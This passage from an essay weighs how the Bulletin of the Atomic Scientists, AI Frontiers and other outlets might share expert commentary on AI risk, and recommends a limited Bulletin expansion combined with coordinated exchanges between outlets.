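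AI researchers can also publish elsewhere. The day after Slovic and Lin's article came out, Time published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, in which the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. The Bulletin exists to print signed warnings like this from specialists. Time had also just run *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a long report on alarm inside the industry. A researcher with something urgent to say would naturally publish where more people would see it, and those who want to reach only colleagues can use the forums.

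The Bulletin can still connect them with people outside their own field. In July 2026, Mecklin moderated a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). The panelists included Jason Pruet of OpenAI, the nuclear scholar Tong Zhao, the Nobel-winning physicist Andre Geim and Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of the technology industry. Few AI newsletters could gather such a group, and fewer could persuade its members to write for one another's readers.

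### Three ways to fill the gap

Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes the first option, in which the Bulletin does more on AI. This would be the quickest way to give AI commentary a large general readership, since the Bulletin's website already has one. It also wouldn't be very expensive. Three more editors, even at roughly the salary advertised for the editor-in-chief, would cost a little under $500,000 a year, about 14 percent of the Bulletin's 2025 revenue. The Bulletin would also need AI researchers on its board, chosen for their knowledge of how developers train and test models. Its funding for this work should not come mainly from one side of the AI debate.

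The risk is that AI would either stay a side subject at the Bulletin or crowd out the others. Older institutions tend to approach a new danger through the ones they already know. In May 2026, for example, the Federation of American Scientists published *Converging Risks*, a report on AI and global security. The title fits the AI work of both the Federation and the Bulletin, which is strongest where AI meets an older threat. That focus leaves out a lot, including most of what worried the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*.

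A new institution could put AI first. Its founders could recruit AI researchers from the start, require authors to disclose their shares and contracts, and commission a reply to every major article. Rabinowitch and Goldsmith likewise started a newsletter for their own field instead of asking an older magazine to cover it. But they could draw on colleagues who had just left the same secret project and largely agreed about the danger. The founders of an AI magazine would have to bring together people who work for competitors or disagree about whether there is a danger. They would also need years to build an audience, and would probably ask the same few donors as everyone else for money.

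People have already copied parts of the Bulletin. IMD copied the clock but not the magazine. AI Frontiers, which is less than two years old, publishes expert commentary and is the closest thing to a new institution in this role, though it lacks the Bulletin's symbol and long record. Anyone planning another should first ask whether it could do something that AI Frontiers couldn't do with more staff and more independent funding.

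The third option is for existing outlets to divide the work. Epoch AI would maintain the statistics, Bengio's team would assess the research, Transformer would report the news, and AI Frontiers and the Bulletin would publish arguments. This is the least expensive option and roughly what happens now. It also lets each group do what it is good at, so nuclear scholars would not have to edit articles on training methods.

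In practice the outlets overlap more than they divide up the subject. AI Frontiers' *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (November 2026) pointed out that most studies of AI and biological weapons test whether AI helps novices, although experts with AI could be far more dangerous. The Bulletin's biosecurity editor could have published the same article. Overlap is useful when different editors notice different mistakes, but nobody is responsible for gaps or contradictions in the outlets' combined coverage. If AI Frontiers and the Bulletin publish opposite conclusions about AI and nuclear war, neither has to tell its readers about the other's.

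The best course for now is probably a limited expansion of the Bulletin combined with a more deliberate version of the third option. The Bulletin should lead on AI in nuclear command, biological weapons and relations between governments, where its editors know the experts and can spot a bad claim. It should leave most questions about training, testing and controlling models to outlets whose editors have comparable knowledge of that field, and publish some of those outlets' best articles for its own larger audience. A new institution makes more sense as a fallback, because founding one is slow and the few people qualified to edit it are already busy.

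The Bulletin and AI Frontiers could try the arrangement cheaply. They could ask Slovic and Lin to trade responses about nuclear war with the AI Frontiers author, then publish the full exchange in both places. Next they could commission a harder exchange, in which someone who has recently trained frontier models explains why people might lose control of them and a skeptic such as Narayanan replies. If the Bulletin's editors couldn't find an AI researcher willing to write the first half, or didn't know enough to edit it, that would be a good reason to look for another publication to fill this role.
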